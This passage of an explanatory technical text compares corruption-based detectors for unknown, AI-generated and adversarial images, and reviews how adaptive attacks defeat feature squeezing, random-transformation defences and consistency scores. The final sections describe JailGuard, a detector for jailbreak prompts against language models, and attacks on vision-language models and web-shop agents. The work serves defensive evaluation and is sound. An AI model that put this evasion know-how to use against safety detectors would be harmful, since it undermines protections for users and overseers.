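| Smaller of noise and blur | 85.1 | 73.7 | 79.4 |
| Smaller of noise and contrastive blur | 85.3 | 78.6 | 82.0 |

Taking the smaller distance did nearly as well as the better change on each kind of image, without anyone having to specify the kind. It falls further behind when one change works almost perfectly. On images from a generator called GLIDE, noise alone had an AUROC of 97.8% and blur alone had 30.0%. MINDER reached only 83.6% because many of the generated images were stable under blur.

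The strength of the noise still matters a lot. Tsai and colleagues got their average of 82.0% with a noise level of 0.009, the best of the ten they tried. At 0.020 the average was 74.0%, lower than for noise alone. (The minimum and maximum headings in the table with these figures seem to be swapped, since the values match the main results only if they are.) They compared the levels on the test benchmarks, so the 82.0% is probably a little optimistic.

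Later work went back to a single corruption. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, found that MINDER did slightly worse than noise alone on two benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.787 against 0.813 and 0.625 against 0.638. Their own detector uses only defocus blur and reads features from a middle layer of CLIP. They select the layer using labelled real and generated images. This detector reached AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.891 on the same benchmarks.

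They also compared eight corruptions on the general images that Tsai and colleagues had used. Defocus blur scored highest, at 0.930, and Gaussian noise lowest, at 0.674. In the earlier study, noise had done much better than blur on these images. The two studies used different networks, layers and kinds of blur, so a pair of corruptions that complement each other in one detector may not in another.

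Even the assumption that real images are more stable can fail. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a noise-based score on seven image generators. At a noise level of 0.01, the AUROC was above 0.5 for all seven. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it fell to 0.405 at a noise level of 0.05 and to 0.149 at 0.3, which means the generated images had become more stable than the real ones. The test used only 100 images per generator, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

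This also limits how much averaging can help. Zhou and Wang put a noise score and an image-reconstruction score on a common scale and averaged them. The average had an AUROC of 0.829, slightly below the 0.835 of the reconstruction score alone, even though the two scores had trouble with different generators. They attribute the lack of improvement to the noise score pointing the wrong way for some generators.

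### Mean, median, minimum or spread?

How the detector summarises the copies is also a choice. This example reuses the earlier cat-and-dog classifier, with a furry-looking rug and a cat-coloured cushion as the unknown objects. The detector now applies four corruptions, one strong enough to destroy the image. All the numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Dog (known) | Rug (unknown) | Cushion (unknown) |
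|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mild blur | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Lower contrast | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Colour removed | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Strong elastic transform | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Mean of all five** | 0.476 | 0.394 | 0.448 |
| **Median** | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| **Minimum** | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Spread (standard deviation)** | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| **Smallest drop from the original** | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

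The mean ranks the dog above both unknown objects, though only narrowly above the cushion. The median ignores the destructive corruption, so it separates the dog from the rug by twice as much as the mean. But it also ignores the only corruption that exposes the cushion as unknown, and gives the cushion the highest score of the three.

The minimum depends entirely on the elastic transform, which lowers the confidence on all three images to about the same level. The spread has a similar problem, because counting a large spread as suspicious makes the dog look more suspicious than the rug.

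The smallest drop is the counterpart of MINDER's rule. It catches the rug, which loses confidence under every corruption, and misses the cushion, which hardly reacts to blur. (MINDER's smaller distance corresponds to the most stable copy, so taking the minimum confidence would be a different rule.)

Without the elastic transform, the minimum becomes 0.54 for the dog, 0.35 for the rug and 0.20 for the cushion, which separates them more widely than the mean does. The spread becomes 0.02, 0.11 and 0.19, which also puts them in the right order. Both measures work well when every corruption is mild enough for known images to survive it, so a developer who uses them still has to screen the corruptions.

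In tests, the best summary depends on the task. TeCo's average AUROC was 0.944 with the standard deviation, 0.912 with the range and only 0.708 with the quartile deviation, which ignores the extreme values. Much of the information about triggers comes from the few corruptions that behave differently. When Stoica and colleagues added random noise to detect unknown images, the median did much better than the spread. They made all their copies with the same kind of change, so no one corruption type could stand out.

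### Learning a weight for each copy

A developer could also avoid choosing a summary by giving each copy its own weight. Harmful corruptions would get a weight near zero, and the choice of configuration would become an ordinary fitting problem.

If the scores are normally distributed, there is a formula for the weights that maximize AUROC:

$$w\propto(\Sigma_k+\Sigma_u)^{-1}(\mu_k-\mu_u)$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\mu_u$ contain the average score of each copy for known and unknown images, and $\Sigma_k$ and $\Sigma_u$ describe how the scores vary together within each group. The developer again needs validation data, because $\mu_u$ and $\Sigma_u$ describe unknown images.

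The earlier example of gentle and harsh corruption shows how much this can matter, if we again treat the two cases as a single corruption tested on two sets of unknown images. On the first set, the gap between known and unknown scores is 2.0 for the original and 1.6 for the copy. The formula gives them weights of 65% and 35%, for an AUROC of 93.6%, hardly better than the 93.3% from equal weights. On the second set, the copy's gap is only 0.6, and the weights from the first set give an AUROC of 89.1%, which is better than equal weights (86.0%) but worse than the original alone (92.1%). The best weight for the copy on the second set is negative.

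Combining 90 corruptions requires fitting 91 weights, so the risk of overfitting is much greater than when choosing a single corruption. Kalita and Singh's fitted combination of consistency measures gives some idea of this risk, since it barely helped on noisy images when its training data contained no noise.

Weights can also be set without labels. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes SAFER, a method for keeping a classifier accurate when some of its inputs are adversarial. SAFER makes several randomly altered copies of each image and measures, over a batch, how well each copy's features agree with those of the others. It drops the copy that agrees least and weights the remaining copies' predictions by this agreement. This gave better accuracy than equal weights in the paper's tests.

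Agreement is a riskier guide for detecting unknown inputs. In the dog example, using it would probably remove the destructive elastic transform. In the cushion example, however, the colourless copy is also an outlier, and giving it less weight would hide the evidence that the object is not a cat. SAFER still requires someone to choose the alterations. Koziak and Guo specify which ones it may draw from, and require every copy to include blurring or another filter that weakens fine detail.

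### What the extra copies cost

With $N$ corrupted copies, a detector like CoVer needs $N+1$ passes per image. The table shows how long each design would take if a full pass took 10 milliseconds and the passes ran one after another.

| Detector | Passes per image | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MSP | 1 | 0.01 s |
| CoVer with one corruption | 2 | 0.02 s |
| MINDER with contrastive blur | at least 4 | 0.04 s |
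| CoVer with twelve corruptions | 13 | 0.13 s |
| TeCo | up to 76 | 0.76 s |
| OT-Detector | 257 | 2.57 s |

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 0.03 seconds to process each one, enough for one corrupted copy but not for twelve. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. These times also exclude corrupting the images. OT-Detector has a further delay because its transport step needs a batch of images, so it can't score each image as it arrives.

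TeCo usually needs fewer than 76 passes, since it stops raising the severity of a corruption once the prediction changes. Liu, Li and colleagues also report good results with a lower maximum severity. Allowing only severity 1 reduces the number of passes to 16. The detector of Huang and colleagues makes two passes but stops both at layer 13 of 24, so it uses only slightly more compute than one full pass.

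An averaged score can also stop early without changing any decision. MSP always lies between 0 and 1, so after $m$ passes with a total score of $T_m$, the detector can already

- accept the image if $T_m\ge(N+1)\lambda$;
- reject it if $T_m+(N+1-m)<(N+1)\lambda$.

With twelve corruptions and a threshold of 0.5, the total must reach 6.5. An image that scores 0.95 every time reaches it after seven of the thirteen passes, and one that scores 0.10 every time can no longer reach it after eight. The rule saves fewer passes on borderline images. For CLIP with a temperature of 1, the rule needs tighter limits than 0 and 1, because the probability is split among 1,000 classes with similar scores and every MSP is close to 0.001.

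## Does the choice hold against someone trying to evade the detector?

The earlier detection tests used unknown images that nobody had designed to evade the detector. A good validation result is much weaker evidence about inputs that an attacker crafts to evade it.

Most research on this problem uses adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes that cause errors. These images served earlier as tuning data, but here they are the attack the detector should flag. Researchers usually limit the changes with a budget. At a budget of 2/255, no pixel value may move by more than 2 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

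A developer could make a set of adversarial images in advance and pick the configuration that catches the most. But this measures performance only against an attacker who ignores the detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows the configuration, makes the images after the developer has chosen it. Let $m(C,x')$ be 1 if configuration $C$ misses the attack image $x'$ and 0 if it catches it. Let $B(x)$ be all the altered versions of $x$ that fool the classifier within the budget, and $a(x)$ the one the developer happened to make. Then

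$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[m(C,a(x))\bigr]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{x'\in B(x)}m(C,x')\Bigr]$$

The left side is the share missed in validation, and the right side is the share that a perfect adaptive attacker would get through. The gap can differ between configurations, so the configuration that looks best in validation may be among the easiest to evade. Nobody can compute the right side exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it using the strongest attacks they can devise. A better attack can always raise the estimate.

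### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, described an early detector that works much like a consistency score. It simplifies, or "squeezes", the image and compares the classifier's probabilities before and after. One squeezer rounds each colour value to fewer levels, which removes small changes. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and a third squeezer averages similar patches from a wider area. The score is the largest change that any squeezer $c_j$ causes:

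$$\max_j\,\lVert p(x)-p(c_j(x))\rVert_1$$

The score runs from 0 to 2, and a high score is suspicious. Xu and colleagues used only legitimate images to set the threshold, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it.

The best strength depended heavily on the dataset. The table shows the share of successful attacks that colour rounding detected on its own. Ordinary images have 8 bits per colour channel, and fewer bits mean stronger rounding.

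| Bits per colour | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 2.2% | 29.3% |
| 3 | | 40.9% | 75.1% |
| 4 | | 44.6% | 66.4% |
| 5 | | 30.9% | 60.6% |

MNIST digits are already nearly black and white, so reducing legitimate ones to one bit hardly affects them. On CIFAR-10, the same reduction changes the predictions for legitimate images so much that the threshold had to rise to 1.9997, and almost no attack could exceed it.

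Xu and colleagues then tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one with the best detection rate over all the attacks (up to eleven). The chosen combinations caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The ImageNet combination used five bits, although three bits had worked much better alone. Because the researchers chose the combinations by the same detection rates they report, these figures are probably a little optimistic even for the attacks they tested.

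### What stronger attacks did to it

An attacker could beat feature squeezing without knowing about the detector. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) kept the published squeezers and thresholds and ran standard attacks at higher strength. One attack got past the CIFAR-10 detector 32% of the time at the strength used in the original experiments, and 100% of the time at the highest strength they tried. On MNIST, the same attack's success rate rose from 0% to 87%. Sharma and Chen judged that the changes to the images were still hard to see. The attack strength in the validation data mattered as much as the type of attack.

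He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested an attacker who knew the detector. Their attack evaded a combination of colour rounding and median filtering on every image they tried, from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This table shows the average change to the images this required. A higher number means the detector was harder to evade.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
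| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter (2 × 2) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, combined in a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Combining the squeezers helped slightly on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 evading the combined detector was easier than defeating colour rounding alone. A stronger corruption could also help the attacker. With a 5 × 5 median filter on MNIST, the change an attacker needed fell to 0.61, less than half of what an undefended network required. On CIFAR-10, squeezing had less effect on the images that evaded the detector than on the untouched originals, with average scores of 0.168 and 0.225 respectively.

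Xu and colleagues replied that He and colleagues had used a lenient threshold of 0.3076. With their own threshold of 0.0029 and a different MNIST network, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. When they also capped the change to each pixel at 0.3 of the full range, the success rate fell to 1%. But they seem to have clipped the finished attacks to fit the cap instead of searching for new ones within it, so 1% may underestimate how often an attack could succeed under the cap.

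Choosing a configuration against an adaptive attacker is also slow. Stored scores let the developer compare configurations on ordinary images with almost no extra computation, but an adaptive attack has to be rerun for each configuration, and Xu and colleagues put the time at about 20 seconds per MNIST image. At that rate, the greedy search described earlier, with 1,014 comparisons on 1,000 images each, would take about 235 days on one machine, so the developer would have to shorten the list of candidates drastically.

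### The consistency score under attack

Kalita and Singh's consistency score, which rewards outputs that stay the same under mild changes, did worse than MSP on ordinary images. They had predicted that it would do better than MSP on adversarial images. To test this, they attacked the 14 CIFAR-10 networks without taking the detector into account, and measured how well each score separated clean images from attacked ones. The last column shows their results on house numbers for comparison.

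| AUROC | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.910 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 |

MSP fell far below 0.5 because the attack made the network more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. The consistency score beat MSP in all 42 runs at every budget. Measuring how far the same six changes moved the network's internal features worked even better.

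Validation data can favor a configuration that fails under attack. The noise-only configuration was the best of the four on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so a developer who validated on SVHN would have picked it. But at attack budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, it usually ranked attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

Kalita and Singh then attacked four of the networks with a method that rewarded both fooling the classifier and stability under the six changes. A weight sets how much stability counts compared with fooling the classifier.

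| Weight on stability | Attacks that succeed, 4/255 | Detection AUROC, 4/255 | Attacks that succeed, 8/255 | Detection AUROC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

At the weight where the AUROC falls to 0.09, only 6% of the attacks changed the prediction. If the AUROC covers all the attacked images, as the description suggests, it mostly measures failed attacks that the detector had little reason to catch. The middle row is more worrying, because the attacker still fools the classifier on 70% of images while detection drops from 0.81 to 0.67. The table doesn't show how many images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, which is the number a developer would most want. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger adaptive attacks, and they do not claim that the score is robust.

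An averaged score like CoVer's may also give some protection against an attacker who ignores the corrupted copies. Suppose an attack raises the original's confidence to 1.00 but the copies stay at 0.20. The average is 0.60 with one copy and 0.26 with twelve. An attacker who knew about the copies would try to raise the average itself. The CoVer results all come from ordinary images, so they don't show how much protection would remain against such an attacker.

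### Does randomness help?

If knowing the configuration helps the attacker, the developer could pick one at random for each image. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of attack images that each choice catches:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 95% | 20% |
| Colour rounding | 30% | 90% |
| One of the two at random | 62.5% | 55% |

If a developer validates on attack A and chooses blur, an attacker who finds out can switch to attack B and evade the detector 80% of the time. Choosing at random between the two corruptions limits the attacker to 45%, but only if the attacker gets one attempt and no image defeats both corruptions. He and colleagues found such images for both of their datasets. If no image from attack B defeats both corruptions, 90% of them defeat exactly one. When the attacker can submit the same image four times and the detector makes a fresh choice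 each time, each of those images has a 15 in 16 chance of getting through at least once. The attacker then succeeds about 84% of the time, compared with 80% against blur alone. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about repeated attempts, and adds that defences are often robust without their randomness.

Xu and colleagues made the cutoff between black and white slightly random on MNIST, and the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. The rate rose to 46.5% when the attack accounted for three possible cutoffs, although many of the resulting images looked suspicious.

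A more ambitious approach is to search for the best random mixture. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied defences that try to keep the classifier's answer correct rather than flag the attack. Each copy of the image goes through a random sequence of transformations, and the classifier averages its predictions over the copies. The paper criticised BaRT, the best-known defence of this kind, because its developers did not justify the transformations and settings they chose.

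They started from 33 transformation types and used Bayesian optimization to tune how often and how strongly each one applies. They validated the settings against an attacker who knew the defence, choosing those that maximized accuracy under attack. Each step of the search required training and attacking a network, so they had to use shorter training and weaker attacks than in the final test. These are the accuracies of the tuned defence. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks.

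| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Earlier attack for random defences | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, the same configuration looks excellent or nearly worthless depending on the attack. Even with careful tuning, random transformations were not competitive with networks trained on adversarial images, which kept 37% accuracy on Imagenette and 45% on CIFAR-10 without any random transformations.

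A later defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", also proved weak against attacks adapted to it. It gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024; not the CoVer team) measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Adapted attacks reduced it to 11%, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. The first version of their evaluation exaggerated the weakness because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, so developers should check the attack as carefully as the defence.

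*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless it has a principled role in the design. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to almost zero for JPEG compression and BaRT under adaptive attacks, while its own defence held up. Because earlier defences have failed under such attacks, the result for DRIFT's own defence needs an independent test.

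### Detectors for language and vision-language models

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to prompts and images that trick a language model into giving harmful answers or doing a different task. It sends several altered versions of the input to the model and flags the input if the meanings of any two responses differ by more than a threshold. The assumption is that attacks depend on exact wording or pixel patterns, so alterations disrupt them more easily than ordinary requests.

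JailGuard has eight ways to alter text, such as deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back. Ten more alter images, including blur, rotation and masking. Its developers found that the choice of alteration greatly affected detection and that different alterations suited different attacks. Their default is a combination built from test results, much as Xu and colleagues did with squeezers. The thresholds, 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images, are specific to GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, so someone using a newer model would have to set them again.

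*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector for CLIP-style models that relies less on any one image change. It measures how an image matches a collection of general phrases, and a small classifier combines several features of those matches, including their stability under weak image changes. A poor choice of change should therefore do less harm, although an attacker could still target the combined result.

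The gap between ordinary and adaptive attacks also appears in these models. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), averaging over noisy copies seemed to protect a model's confidence from manipulation by attacks not designed to counter the averaging, but it failed in every tested case against attacks that were. This test included only some of the paper's models.

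*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar drop for AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. When the attacker knew the defence, the agents' accuracy under attack fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with Gaussian noise. The samples are small, but both drops are well outside the margins of error. In tests of another defence on these pages, the robustness came from using one overall noise level. Estimating the level separately for each image didn't improve robustness, even against an attacker who didn't know the defence.
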